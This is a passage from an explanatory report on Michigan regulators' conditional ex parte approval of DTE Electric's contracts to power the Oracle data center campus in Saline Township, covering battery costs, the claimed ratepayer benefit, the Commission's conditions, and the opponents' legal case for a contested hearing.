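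DTE Electric found the battery projects through a request for bids it issued in May 2025 to meet an earlier storage commitment. According to Foley, it had agreed in a 2023 settlement over its integrated resource plan to add 780 MW of storage between 2025 and 2028. It picked the highest-scoring bids for that commitment and then chose batteries for the campus from the rest. This order favors other customers because Green Chile Ventures pays for the lower-scoring projects.

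### What the batteries will cost

DTE Electric put the average cost of the three batteries at $14.40 per kilowatt-month. This is a levelized cost, meaning the constant price that would recover all of a project's costs over its life. For 332 MW, or 332,000 kilowatts, it comes to:

$14.40 × 332,000 × 12 ≈ $57.4 million a year

If the remaining batteries cost the same, all 1,383 MW would cost the $239 million a year mentioned earlier. Neither that total nor the figure it is extrapolated from is what Green Chile Ventures will be billed. Its charges for batteries that DTE Electric owns will generally start higher and fall over time, before any credit for market revenue. At full load, the campus would use 12.1 terawatt-hours a year, so $239 million would add about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

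The later batteries could well cost more. DTE Electric has already taken the bids it liked best, first for its resource plan and then for the campus, and the first three projects also get federal tax credits. All three qualify for a credit of 30% of eligible costs, and DTE Electric expects another 10% for using enough American-made equipment. Cold Creek and Pine River get a further 10% because they are in "energy communities", a federal category for places that have depended on fossil fuels. Together, the credits would cover half the eligible costs of those two projects and 40% of Fish Creek's.

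DTE Electric said it took steps in 2025 to protect these credits from later changes to federal rules on foreign suppliers. A battery without that protection, or without the extra 10% credits, would have a higher revenue requirement even if the equipment cost the same.

### How much of the remaining 1,051 MW has approval

The first three batteries provide 24% of the storage that the energy storage agreement allows. DTE Electric told the Commission that it would seek approval for the other 1,051 MW later, including batteries that other companies own.

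Foley said the utility would aim for the ownership split in its resource plan settlement, about 65% utility-owned and 35% third-party. That works out to roughly 899 MW and 484 MW. The Commission's 27 March news release described all 1,383 MW as company-owned, but its order from the same day recorded the plan to use third-party projects as well.

The Michigan Public Service Commission approved ten new DTE Electric battery projects in March and April 2026. It approved four of them on 30 April, according to its *MPSC takes additional steps to improve utility reliability and grid resilience* (2026).

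| Project | Size | Ownership | Approved | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Creek | 132 MW | DTE Electric | 27 March | Saline campus |
| Cold Creek | 100 MW | DTE Electric | 27 March | Saline campus |
| Pine River | 100 MW | DTE Electric | 27 March | Saline campus |
| Big Mitten | 450 MW | Third party | 27 March | Resource plan |
| Monroe I | 350 MW | DTE Electric | 27 March | Resource plan |
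| Fermi | 200 MW | DTE Electric | 27 March | Resource plan |
| Meridian | 295 MW | DTE Electric | 30 April | Grid reliability |
| Isabella | 190 MW | DTE Electric | 30 April | Grid reliability |
| Tuscola II | 100 MW | Third party | 30 April | Grid reliability |
| Coldwater River | 75 MW | Third party | 30 April | Grid reliability |

Only the first 332 MW is definitely for the campus. The April projects total 660 MW, and the Commission did not name a customer for them when it announced the approvals. It said they would help maintain reliability as the state's "load profile continues to change", which could refer to data centers.

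At least part of the 660 MW may be for Oracle. The 1,000 MW that the Commission approved for the resource plan in March already exceeded what the settlement required, so the April batteries probably meet a newer need. Two of them are third-party projects, and DTE Electric had said it would seek approval for some third-party batteries for the campus, though it did not name any. But the Commission approved the April batteries in a separate case, whereas the first three went through the same case as the Oracle contracts. Google's campus in Van Buren Township could also need storage, although Allnutt did not report approval of its contracts until October. Foley promised that each application would identify any battery built for the Saline campus, so DTE Electric's application for the four projects should show whether any of them are.

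If all 660 MW were for Oracle, 992 MW had been approved by the end of April and 391 MW still needed approval. If none of it was, 1,051 MW still needed approval.

The Commission's figure of 2,606 MW for DTE Electric's total storage after the March approvals appears to include all 1,383 MW for the campus. Adding the 1,000 MW for the resource plan and the 220 MW Trenton Channel battery, an earlier project, gives 2,603 MW. The figure therefore does not show that the rest of the campus storage had been approved.

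In May 2026, DTE Energy (2026) announced a $1.6 billion agreement with LG Energy Solution Vertech for batteries at eight projects, with a combined 1.5 gigawatts of power and 6 gigawatt-hours of storage. DTE did not name the projects, but they may be Trenton Channel and the seven DTE-owned projects in the table, which have a similar combined capacity of 1,587 MW. If so, the agreement covers the campus's first three batteries but adds no capacity beyond what the Commission had already approved.

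The company also said that the batteries Oracle is funding would alone meet DTE's share of Michigan's 2030 storage target. The target is 2,500 MW statewide and DTE Electric is one of the state's two largest utilities, so the company must be counting far more than the first 332 MW.

Time is short for any batteries that still lack approval. If they took as long as the first three, about 15 months from approval to operation, DTE Electric would have needed approval by September 2026 to have them ready for full load in December 2027. LG's deliveries are also spread over two years, so some of that equipment may not arrive until 2028. Green Chile Ventures could allow more time by using its right to delay full load by up to 12 months. Otherwise, DTE Electric would have to use spare capacity at its existing plants or buy capacity in the market until the batteries were ready.

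## The utility's case that the campus will lower other customers' bills

DTE Electric will spend heavily to serve the campus, but it expects its other customers to save money overall. It calls this net saving the "affordability benefit." It reasons that many of a utility's costs are fixed, so a large new customer who pays the standard rate takes over part of what other customers pay now.

### The fixed-cost argument

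Power plants, substations and lines cost about the same to own however much they are used, and DTE Electric's customers are already paying for them. Neal Foley testified for DTE Electric that Green Chile Ventures would help pay these costs. Through Rate D11, it would contribute to the existing power plants and the distribution system. Through the power supply surcharge, it would contribute to transmission and the utility's wind and solar farms, as well as paying for its own fuel.

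The surcharge is particularly favorable to other customers because it is charged per kilowatt-hour, and the campus will take a larger share of energy than of peak demand. At full load, the campus would account for about 21% of the energy DTE Electric sells but perhaps only 12% of its peak demand, counting the campus's own use in both totals.

New customers can also force a utility to buy new capacity, which could cancel the saving. DTE Electric points to the energy storage agreement, under which Green Chile Ventures will pay for the batteries separately while still paying for the capacity of the existing plants through Rate D11. In that sense the company pays for capacity twice, although it gets some of the money back as market revenue from the batteries.

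Suppose a small utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, all paid by its existing customers. A new factory opens and pays $20 million a year toward those costs at the standard rate. It also covers the cost of the fuel used to generate its power. To serve the factory, the utility needs a substation that costs $5 million a year and batteries that cost $12 million a year.

| Case | Factory's payment toward fixed costs | Costs added to general rates | Left for other customers |
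|---|---|---|---|
| No factory | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Factory pays for the batteries separately | $20 million | $5 million | $85 million |
| Battery costs go into general rates | $20 million | $17 million | $97 million |
| Same, but the substation costs $10 million a year | $20 million | $22 million | $102 million |

In the last case, the other customers lose $2 million a year. The argument fails whenever the costs added to general rates exceed what the new customer pays toward them. The second and third cases show that DTE Electric's claim depends heavily on the storage agreement, without which most of the saving disappears.

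### DTE Electric's estimate

DTE Electric estimated that the campus would be responsible for about 18% of the utility's total costs under the current formulas for dividing costs among customer classes. This figure is plausible because it falls between the campus's share of energy use and its share of peak demand, both of which the formulas use.

Other customers would not save 18%, however, because the campus's share includes costs that the campus itself creates. If it pays 18% of the new total, everyone else pays 82%, and they gain only if:

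82% × (existing costs + added costs) < existing costs

DTE Electric's argument holds as long as serving the campus adds less than about 22% to the utility's existing costs. Foley testified that the utility's total costs would rise but that the cost of service would fall for every class of existing customers.

DTE Electric estimates that the yearly benefit will be near zero in 2026, before the campus opens, rise to almost $300 million in 2029, and then decline. Foley did not explain the decline. The substation and transmission upgrades are unlikely to be the cause, because their yearly cost falls as they depreciate. New solar farms may be part of the reason if DTE Electric adds them gradually.

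### Whether $300 million is a yearly figure

DTE Energy told investors in December 2025 that the campus would bring $300 million in annual benefits once "fully ramped", Planet Detroit reported. That figure describes the best year. Chief executive Joi Harris repeated the annual figure in July 2026 on DTE Energy's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

Other accounts don't state the period that the $300 million covers. T&D World's *Michigan Regulators Approve DTE Data Center Power Contracts with Added Ratepayer Protections* put the net benefit at "about $300 million", which a reader could easily take for the total over the contract. Commission chair Dan Scripps also gave no period when he told Planet Detroit (2026) that the Commission would defend its approval to secure an estimated $300 million in benefits.

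DTE's own statements make comparison difficult. On the July call, Harris gave the Oracle benefit per year but put Google's at roughly $1.7 billion over the life of its contract. DTE Energy has also told customers that the two contracts will contribute nearly $9 billion to the electric system through 2045. That can't be the net saving, at least on the company's other figures. Even if the Oracle benefit stayed at $300 million for 17 years, the total for both campuses would be:

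$300 million × 17 + $1.7 billion = $6.8 billion

The $9 billion probably counts what the two customers will pay before DTE Electric subtracts the cost of serving them.

If the Commission divided the peak saving of $300 million among customers in the same way it divided the February 2026 rate increase, a household would save about $6.10 a month.

### What goes into the estimate

According to Foley, the estimate takes account of:

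- the revenue from Green Chile Ventures
- the extra fuel and purchased power needed to serve the campus
- the estimated cost of distribution and transmission upgrades
- the cost of meeting the state's renewable energy requirement, which grows with the utility's sales
- the loss of some sales to retail open access. (Michigan caps this at 10% of a utility's sales, so a large new load makes room for more customers to leave.)

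For the renewable energy requirement, DTE Electric assumed about 1,800 MW of new solar, the midpoint between scenarios of 443 MW and 3,247 MW from another company witness, Kevin Bilyeu. Because the scenarios are so far apart, the benefit could differ a good deal from the published figure. Foley did not give the benefit under either scenario, and the model is not in the public record.

The other inputs allow a rough check on the size of the benefit. The campus's demand charges at full load would be about $285 million a year at 2025 rates. Foley expected the substation to cost customers about $35 million a year at first, and the transmission upgrades about $30 million:

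$285 million − $35 million − $30 million = $220 million

To reach almost $300 million, DTE Electric would need about $80 million more a year, plus enough to cover the net cost of the new solar. Some of that could come from higher demand charges by 2029. The rest would have to come from what remains of the charges per kilowatt-hour after DTE Electric pays for the campus's fuel and purchased power. The full benefit therefore seems to depend on the computers running close to full load, but the minimum bill covers only the demand charges.

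According to Foley, the benefit will reduce existing rates "all else equal", meaning if no other costs change. If other costs do change, rates will be lower than they would have been without the campus, but could still rise.

### The offer to delay the next rate increase

In 2026, DTE began to link data center projects to a pause in rate requests. It had filed a new rate case on 28 April, about two months after the previous one ended. It is seeking more than $470 million a year, according to *DTE ties rate stability to data center projects* (Walton, 2026). Even in its best year, the $300 million benefit would offset less than two-thirds of the requested increase.

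DTE Energy published Harris's commitment that "we will refrain from filing another rate request until at least 2028". The commitment depends on the first data center coming online "as planned by the end of 2027" and on DTE receiving "other regulatory approvals". Harris said this would give customers two years without a rate increase after the current case.

On the July call, Harris gave more detail about one of those approvals. The rates in the current case assume a certain amount of load from the Oracle campus. If the load grows faster than that, DTE Electric will collect more than it planned, and it has proposed a mechanism to return the excess margin to customers. Harris said that if the Commission approves the mechanism as filed, DTE "would not expect" to file again until at least 2028, which is a weaker promise than "will refrain".

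In practice, DTE Electric is offering to skip one rate case filing. Foley's list of his earlier testimony includes a DTE Electric rate case for every year from 2022 to 2025, and the company filed again in 2026, so the next would normally come in 2027. Because a case can take ten months, a filing in April 2027 could bring new rates around February 2028. If the company waited until January 2028 to file, new rates could take effect around November 2028. The minimum delay is about eight months, and the gap between increases would be closer to 20 months than two years.

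The commitment also depends on a schedule that DTE Electric does not control. Green Chile Ventures has the right to delay full load past the end of 2027, and doing so could release DTE from its offer. Attorney General Dana Nessel objected to the conditions as soon as DTE announced them, calling the offer "a ransom note" rather than a commitment (The Sun Times News, 2026).

Bills could still rise during the pause. The power supply surcharge changes outside rate cases, and DTE Electric has asked to put nearly $800 million of investment by 2030 into a separate mechanism for recovering grid costs. Harris said the mechanism would reduce the need for frequent rate cases.

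DTE can delay its next rate increase because the campus's payments will cover costs that it would otherwise ask other customers to pay, so the pause is not a separate saving on top of the $300 million. Those customers would receive at least part of the benefit through a later rate increase rather than a cut in their bills.

On an investor call in April 2026, Harris said DTE had done something similar during the COVID pandemic, when people used more electricity at home and the company passed savings back to customers. She said adding the Google contract could let the company "push out cases even further", according to MarketBeat. The Commission has since approved that contract, but the published commitment still runs only to 2028.

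DTE's investment plans will push rates up. On 5 November 2026, DTE Energy (2026) credited data center growth with "unprecedented customer affordability benefits", but the company also increased its investment plan by 30% (Walton, 2026). It now plans to invest about $44 billion in its electric and gas utilities over five years, with $6.1 billion in 2026 alone (secwatch.observer, 2026).

The substation costs about $35 million a year on a $300 million investment. At that ratio, $300 million a year would cover the initial yearly cost of about $2.6 billion of new equipment, or roughly two-fifths of what the two utilities planned to invest in 2026. The comparison is loose because some of that spending serves gas customers and the yearly cost of equipment falls as it depreciates. But household rates could still rise even if the campus delivers everything DTE Electric expects.

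### Other supporters and their reasons

The project's other supporters have talked more about jobs and investment than about electricity rates. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who has called the campus "the largest one-time investment in state history", sent a letter of support in early December 2025, around the time of the Commission's online hearing. She wrote that the data center would create jobs and that her office had reviewed its protections for the environment and ratepayers, Planet Detroit reported. Union representatives at the hearing also emphasized the economic benefits.

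Related Digital and Blackstone made a similar case when they announced their financing in April 2026. According to Michigan Public, they promised:

- 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 jobs at the site and 1,500 across the county
- millions of dollars a year in new tax revenue
- $14 million for the local fire department and community investment.

DTE Electric argues that Oracle will finance all of the campus's battery storage and that this will save ratepayers money.

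Foley gave the same figures for construction and on-site jobs in his testimony and described the construction jobs as temporary. He listed jobs and tax revenue as benefits in addition to the affordability benefit, so the $300 million does not include them. Most of DTE Electric's customers live outside Saline Township and would receive little of the local money. The tax revenue may also be smaller than the investment suggests, since the township has approved an abatement on up to $4.8 billion of the project and Green Chile Ventures is seeking a state sales tax exemption.

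## The Commission's case for approval with conditions

The Commission approved both special contracts on 18 December 2025 by a vote of 3–0. It accepted DTE Electric's argument that the campus would save other customers money, and it attached conditions to protect those customers if that proved wrong. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2025) record the commissioners' explanations of their votes. Some of these remarks go further than the order, which is the official decision.

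### Why the Commission approved the contracts

The Commission found that conditional approval would not raise rates or the cost of service "for any customers", that the contracts protect DTE Electric against stranded costs, and that the campus would take on a share of the utility's fixed costs. These findings are from the order, which the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club quote at length in their appeal brief.

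The Commission reasoned in part that Michigan utilities must by law serve customers in their territory. Without the special contracts, Green Chile Ventures could have asked for ordinary service under Rate D11, which has much looser terms. Commission chair Dan Scripps said in the Michigan Public Service Commission newsletter that the added protections "would not be available under existing tariffs" unless the Commission approved the contracts.

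This is a good argument for having special contracts, but a weaker one for approving these contracts on the utility's application alone, because the Commission could have examined the same terms in a contested case.

Commissioner Shaquila Myers cited a "minimum termination fee" of $2.3 billion under the supply agreement and $3.9 billion under the storage agreement. Those figures are closer to maximums, because both payments shrink in later years. The storage figure probably also assumes that DTE Electric has built or contracted for all 1,383 MW of batteries.

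The commissioners also relied on their staff's review of material that the public can't see. Commissioner Katherine Peretick said the commissioners and staff had read the full contracts, including the amounts of collateral, and had studied DTE Electric's affordability model in detail. Scripps said the staff can "ask questions, test assumptions, and reproduce modeling results".

The environmental groups doubt that the review went that far. They say the Commission and its staff could see the contracts and the model only on a read-only website, where they could not use the model's formulas to check its calculations. In the order, the Commission wrote that it had "verified that the model shows an affordability benefit", which is a narrower claim than saying the benefit will occur. According to the order, the staff also received two cost-of-service studies and rate models, so it may have tested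 more than the website allowed. But the public record does not include the material the staff audited or a statement of what the staff concluded.

### The campus must cover the cost of serving it

The main condition concerns what the campus pays. The Commission based its approval on "the assumption, as represented by DTE Electric" that Green Chile Ventures' obligations under Rate D11 and the two contracts "will at least cover the costs to serve the Customer", including generation, transmission and distribution. The Commission said the companies did not need to amend the contracts, but it gave DTE Electric 30 days to accept the conditions by letter. If the utility refused, it could apply again through a contested case.

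In a March 2026 news release, the Michigan Attorney General quoted a firmer version, probably from the formal directions at the end of the order. This version refers to "payments made by Green Chile Ventures" instead of its obligations, and adds that the costs of serving the company "are not covered by other customers". The difference would matter if Green Chile Ventures stopped paying, because its obligations might still cover the costs even though its payments did not.

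Neither version defines the cost of serving the campus. It could mean only the costs that the campus adds, such as the substation. It could also mean the campus's share of all DTE Electric's costs, including those of existing power plants. The utility estimates that share at 18%.

If the condition requires the campus to cover only the costs it adds, it protects other customers from a loss but does not guarantee them a saving. DTE Electric could meet the condition even if the campus paid exactly those added costs and contributed nothing toward the $300 million yearly benefit.

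The condition also compares totals, so Green Chile Ventures could pay more than enough overall while one group, such as retail open access customers, ended up worse off.

### Who pays if the money falls short

Peretick told the meeting that approval was "contingent upon DTE Electric agreeing to bear all the risk" of costs it could not recover from Green Chile Ventures. She said this was why she was comfortable voting for ex parte approval. In announcing the decision, the Michigan Public Service Commission also described DTE's responsibility for unrecovered costs as a condition.

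The order is less clear. In it, the Commission "specifically cautions" DTE Electric that if Green Chile Ventures defaulted and its collateral did not cover the loss, "any unrecovered costs shall not be borne by ratepayers", and DTE Electric would be responsible for them. The environmental groups argue that this caution is not a condition and that its legal effect is unclear. They asked the Commission to clarify the point on rehearing, but it denied their petition.

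A binding condition would require DTE Electric to accept the loss to keep its approval. With the caution, the Commission instead tells the utility how it expects to treat the loss later. The caution would still matter, because DTE Electric cannot add a cost to its rates without the Commission's permission. But a later Commission could find it easier to depart from a warning than from a commitment the utility had accepted in writing.

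The caution is also limited to a default by Green Chile Ventures with too little collateral, whereas Peretick said DTE Electric would bear any extra costs if its affordability analysis proved too optimistic "for any reason". If Green Chile Ventures paid every bill but the campus cost more to serve than expected, other customers would have to rely on the main cost condition for protection.

### The campus loses power first in a shortage

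The Commission also required DTE Electric to update its emergency procedures. If a shortage forces the utility to cut off customers, it must reduce or interrupt the campus's supply before anyone else's. Scripps said the utility could do this directly or through a curtailment arrangement, which usually means the customer agrees to cut its use when asked.

With the data center at full load, DTE Electric could cut up to 1,383 MW this way, perhaps an eighth of the utility's peak demand, before any other customer lost power. If the campus has backup generators, some of its computers could keep running.

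This condition is easier to check than the cost condition, but it will rarely apply. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state has not had a forced power cut for lack of generating capacity since MISO's energy market began. The condition would not prevent outages caused by storms, and it would do little in a sudden failure like the 2003 blackout, which spread too quickly for a utility to choose whom to cut off. It also does not protect other customers from high wholesale prices when power is scarce but nobody has to be cut off.

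### Reports, surcharges and a new tariff

The Commission ordered a series of filings to separate the campus's effect on costs from everything else. Scripps said they would help the Commission "enforce the condition that no costs are ultimately borne by other customers". The main ones are:

| Filing | When due |
|---|---|
| Letter accepting the conditions | 17 January 2026 |
| Proposed tariff for very large customers | 18 March 2026 |
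| Cost-of-service studies and a proposed administrative fee for future data centers | Next rate case, which DTE Electric filed in April 2026 |
| Power plants and storage needed with and without the campus | Next integrated resource plan, due in December 2026, and first clean energy plan |
| Renewable energy needed with and without the campus | With the integrated resource plan |
| Effect of the campus on the capacity requirement | Next yearly capacity demonstration |
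| Cost of meeting the energy-saving target with the campus included | Next energy-saving plan |
| Affordability benefit actually realized | Every year |

In the renewable energy plan, DTE Electric must look at ways to recover any added costs without a fixed charge per meter. The campus may have only a few meters, so it could pay very little under such a charge.

The energy-saving requirement addresses a similar problem. DTE Electric runs programs that help customers use less electricity, with a yearly savings target of 2% of sales. At full load, the campus would raise that target by:

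12.1 terawatt-hours × 2% ≈ 242 gigawatt-hours

That would be an increase of about 27%. The Commission told the utility to analyze new surcharges that would keep the extra program costs from affecting other customers.

The new tariff will not apply to the Saline campus. According to Planet Detroit (2025), Mike Byrne, the Commission's chief operating officer, said DTE Electric must also propose cost allocation and rates that make future large customers pay for their own grid connections. Later data centers may therefore pay directly for equipment like the Saline substation, but DTE Electric plans to recover most of that substation's cost through general rates.

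DTE Electric met the first deadline by filing its acceptance letter on 15 January 2026. It is unclear whether the company had made the other filings due by early December. Those filings could not yet show a realized benefit, because the campus is not due to draw power until January 2027. The first annual report to cover a full year of payments will probably come in 2028. The Commission has allowed DTE Electric to file these annual reports under seal, so the public may not see the results.

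### The wording of DTE Electric's acceptance

*AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts* (Mathews, 2026) quotes the main passage of DTE Electric's letter, which did not simply repeat the cost condition. The utility accepted the conditions in the order, "including that", consistent with its application and the Commission's findings, "the aggregate revenues generated by the customer will cover the costs to serve them".

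Attorney General Dana Nessel argued that the word "aggregate" changed the promise by allowing DTE Electric to let other customers subsidize the campus at first, as long as the campus's total payments exceeded its total costs by the end of the contract. The letter also omits the statement that other customers will not cover the campus's costs. Nessel called the letter a counterproposal and said the case should therefore go to a contested hearing.

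An invented example shows why the timing matters:

| Year | Cost of serving the customer | Customer's payments | Shortfall or surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million shortfall |
| 2 | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million shortfall |
| 3 | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million surplus |
| Total | $300 million | $300 million | None |

The customer pays its costs overall, but other customers may have to cover $50 million for the first two years. Some of them might move away before they get it back.

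For the Saline campus, this period could be short. DTE Electric expects the substation and transmission upgrades to cost other customers about $65 million a year at first, or $5.4 million a month. At 2025 rates, the minimum bill for each megawatt of contracted capacity is:

80% × 1,000 kilowatts × $17.20 = $13,760 a month

The minimum bill would therefore exceed $5.4 million a month once contracted capacity reached about 394 MW, or 28% of the maximum. If capacity rose steadily from January to December 2027, it would pass that level around April.

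This estimate leaves out the cost of new renewable energy and any share of the cost of existing plants. The gap could also last longer if the substation's cost entered rates on time but Green Chile Ventures used its right to delay the load by up to a year.

DTE Electric denied weakening the condition. "We accepted those conditions", it said in a statement to Mathews, adding that they included making sure its customers would not subsidize data center rates.

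The Commission sided with the utility in March 2026. According to Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel, it found that the reference to aggregate revenues "does not change or somehow endanger the cost allocations" it had placed on the approval. Nessel said this reply did not address her concern and suggested that the Commission had intended to allow a subsidy in the early years.

Nessel's conclusion goes too far. DTE Electric accepted the order's conditions as a whole and introduced its paraphrase with the word "including", so the original wording should still apply. *In the matter of the application of DTE Electric Company* (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2026), the order that approved the first batteries on the same day, states that the December conditions "remain applicable". Still, the Commission could have settled the matter by stating that the campus must cover its costs every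 year, and Nessel's account of the ruling includes no such statement.

DTE Electric also reserved the right to challenge any future Commission decision and to withdraw its acceptance if the Commission changed the conditions on rehearing. The Commission denied rehearing, so the right to withdraw has probably lapsed. But the utility could still go to court if the Commission later stopped it from recovering a cost of serving the campus.

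### How the Commission could enforce the conditions

At the December meeting, Myers said the Commission can enforce the conditions by assigning costs to the campus in future rate cases. It can also issue a show-cause order at any time, which would require DTE Electric to explain why the Commission should not act against it.

On the day of the vote, the Michigan Attorney General (2025) questioned the conditions, saying the Commission "at least purports" to have imposed some. In her January petition for rehearing, Nessel argued that many of them seemed to require only "repeated assurances" from DTE Electric, with no further evidence. She also questioned whether the utility could serve as the financial backstop for the campus.

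The environmental groups make a more detailed case. They say the Commission:

- named no proceeding in which it would compare the campus's costs with its payments
- did not require DTE Electric to prove that the payments were enough
- specified no remedy if they were not.

They also point out that Green Chile Ventures did not sign the acceptance letter. The contracts state that they are the "entire agreement" between the companies, so a promise by DTE Electric to the Commission cannot add to what its customer owes.

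That last objection matters less if the Commission enforces the condition against DTE Electric. It does not need Green Chile Ventures' consent to bar the utility from charging other customers for a cost, which the utility's shareholders would then bear. The Commission could also raise Rate D11, which Green Chile Ventures has agreed to pay as revised, but a general increase would affect the other large customers on that rate.

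The lack of a set comparison is a bigger problem, because the Commission can refuse a cost only if someone shows that the campus caused it and did not pay for it. That may be easy for the substation, but it will be harder for a new power plant that serves all customers. Rate cases are contested, so Nessel and other parties could pursue the question there. They might obtain the sealed benefit reports if they agree to keep them confidential.

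A separate battery decision shows how the Commission can approve storage before deciding who pays for it. On 27 March 2026 it approved 1,000 MW of storage for DTE Electric's resource plan, which had identified a need for 850 MW. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2026), Peretick urged the utility to assign the extra 150 MW to another need. Otherwise, she said, the utility would have to prove that the cost was reasonable before recovering it from customers. The Saline campus could be such a need, since most of its batteries still lacked approval.

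The Michigan Public Service Commission denied the rehearing petitions 3–0 at the same meeting, and the minutes record no discussion before the vote. It said the petitioners had no standing and had not identified an error or new evidence that would justify a rehearing. It also said in the rehearing order that cost allocation had been "front and center" in the case. The environmental groups respond that nobody could comment on the cost condition beforehand because the Commission introduced it in the December order.

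In January, a Commission spokesperson said the order required "the strongest consumer protections for a data center power contract in the country" (Davidson, 2026). Stronger terms than those in other states would not answer the objections about how the Commission will enforce its conditions.

The first good test may not come until DTE Electric's next rate case, when the Commission could compare a full year of the campus's payments with the costs in general rates. The current case must end by about February 2027, when the campus will have been drawing power for two months at most, and the utility has offered not to file another until at least 2028. In the meantime, the Commission can review the power supply surcharge or issue a show-cause order.

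## The opponents' case that the law required a public hearing

The opponents argue that Michigan law entitled them to question DTE Electric's evidence before the Commission approved the contracts, rather than in a rate case a year or more later. Five parties or groups of parties asked for a contested case in November 2025, and three of them have since gone to the Michigan Court of Appeals. They want the court to cancel the approval and send the contracts back to the Commission for a hearing. The Commission could still approve the contracts after that hearing.

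### Who objected, and what each wants

Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents the public in utility cases, asked for a contested case on 6 November, six days after DTE Electric first applied. She wanted to read the full contracts, check the claim that existing customers' rates would not rise, and examine the collateral and exit fees. She also regards the case as a test for later projects, saying in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026) that it concerned "every future data center case that comes before the Commission".

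The Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and Sierra Club filed a joint petition with the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan, which represents household customers. The petition opposed ex parte approval of both contracts, according to a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams. The Citizens Utility Board did not join the appeal.

The Association of Businesses Advocating Tariff Equity (ABATE), which represents large industrial customers, argued that retail open access customers would pay more for delivery and that the campus's demand would raise wholesale power prices. The Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association also asked to take part and later appealed.

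The Environmental Law & Policy Center (ELPC), the Ecology Center, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Vote Solar filed together. They wanted the Commission to examine the effect on Michigan's clean energy goals as well as rates. In ELPC's *Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE’s Saline Township Data Center Power Plan*, ELPC attorney Katie Duckworth said the quick approval only postponed the renewable energy questions until the next integrated resource plan, when they would be harder to deal with.

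| Opponent | Asked for a contested case | Asked for a rehearing | Appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General Dana Nessel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Michigan Environmental Council, NRDC and Sierra Club | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens Utility Board of Michigan | Yes | No | No |
| ABATE | Yes | No | No |
| ELPC and its three partners | Yes | No | No |

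More than 20 state lawmakers also wrote to ask for a full evidentiary hearing, according to the Sierra Club. The online hearing on 3 December did not satisfy the opponents, because people could only comment. When the Commission announced the hearing, Nessel said there was still no "meaningful intervention and review", according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Statement on MPSC Announcement of “Public Hearing”* (2025).

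### The documents that only the Commission saw

The commissioners and their staff viewed the full contracts and the affordability model on a read-only website, under a nondisclosure agreement between DTE Electric and the Commission dated 12 November 2025. The Commission never received copies, according to the appeal brief of the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club. Its official record therefore contains only redacted versions of the contracts and omits the model.

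In a contested case, Nessel's experts could have tested the model without DTE Electric having to publish it. Utilities' evidence often contains trade secrets, and the usual solution is a protective order, which lets the other parties' lawyers and experts read the material if they keep it confidential.

The environmental groups also object to the evidence in the record. Neal Foley did not swear to his written testimony for DTE Electric, and nobody cross-examined him. Two expert witnesses, Sebastian Coppola for Nessel and Caroline Palmer for the environmental groups, filed affidavits on what they saw as technical problems in DTE Electric's description of the model.

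On 26 November, DTE Electric published a table of rates with and without the campus as an attachment to one of its briefs. The Commission later wrote that this attachment made two cost-of-service studies and the rate models "publicly available". The environmental groups dispute this, saying that the attachment summarizes the results of one study, without the inputs or formulas a reader would need to check them, and includes no rate models.

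The Commission answers that its staff did the checking, to "substantiate the validity of the request for ex parte treatment". This reasonably answers the charge that nobody checked, because the staff examine utility models as part of their job and had no stake in the deal.

It is a weaker answer to the objection that nobody else can see the documents. The judges now have to decide whether evidence supports the Commission's findings, but they can't read what the staff read. An agency can normally give a court a confidential document under seal, but the staff read these on a read-only website, so the Commission may have no copies to give. The environmental groups argue that the court's rules would not let anyone add the documents now.

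### What the statute requires

The dispute over the hearing turns on two parts of one Michigan statute, MCL 460.6a. The opponents read them in this order:

1. Under section 6a(1), a utility needs the Commission's approval to raise its rates, or to change a rate in a way that will raise the cost of service to its customers.
2. Before giving that approval, the Commission must notify the people affected and allow them "a reasonable opportunity for a full and complete hearing".
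3. Under section 6a(3), the Commission may skip the notice and hearing for a change in rates that "will not result in an increase in the cost of service".

The environmental groups argue that DTE Electric had the burden of proving it more likely than not that costs would not rise, and that any doubt about this was a reason to hold a hearing. They emphasize the words "will not" and argue that a utility has not met the test if it shows only that costs *may not* rise.

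The two sides disagree most about the word "result". Suppose the Commission approves a contract this year, the utility builds a substation next year to carry it out, and the Commission adds its cost to everyone's rates the year after. The opponents would say the increase resulted from the contract, while the Commission would say it resulted from the later rate decision and that the contract only gave the utility a reason to request the increase.

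The opponents also measure cost by the money DTE Electric will spend and plans to recover from all its customers, while the Commission subtracts what the campus will pay.

That calculation is hard to apply to retail open access customers, who would pay more for delivery with no offsetting saving on power. The opponents point out that this comes from DTE Electric's own attachment. The Commission found that there would be no increase "for any customers", so it can't easily reply that few customers would pay more. This is probably the opponents' best factual point, since they can make it without seeing the model. It still depends on their reading of "result", because no delivery charge went up on the day of the approval.

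Nessel also argues that the Commission used an exception that did not apply. The exception, in section 6a(3), covers only an "alteration or amendment in rates or rate schedules", and she says DTE Electric itself stated that its application was neither.

This argument could weaken the case for a hearing, because the hearing requirement in section 6a(1) also concerns increases and changes in rates. If the contracts do not change a rate, they may fall outside both provisions, and Nessel would need some other basis for the right to a hearing. The Commission's rule on special contracts, *Filing special contracts* in the Michigan Administrative Code, requires a utility to apply for approval when it agrees to serve a customer on terms that its published rates do not cover, but it does not mention a hearing.

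### The 1997 decision on a discount for Upjohn

The Commission relied mainly on *Attorney General v Public Service Commission*, a 1997 Court of Appeals decision. Consumers Energy, Michigan's other large electric utility, had agreed to give one customer, Upjohn, a discount. The Commission approved the contract without a hearing. The attorney general at the time objected that Consumers might later raise other customers' rates to replace the lost revenue.

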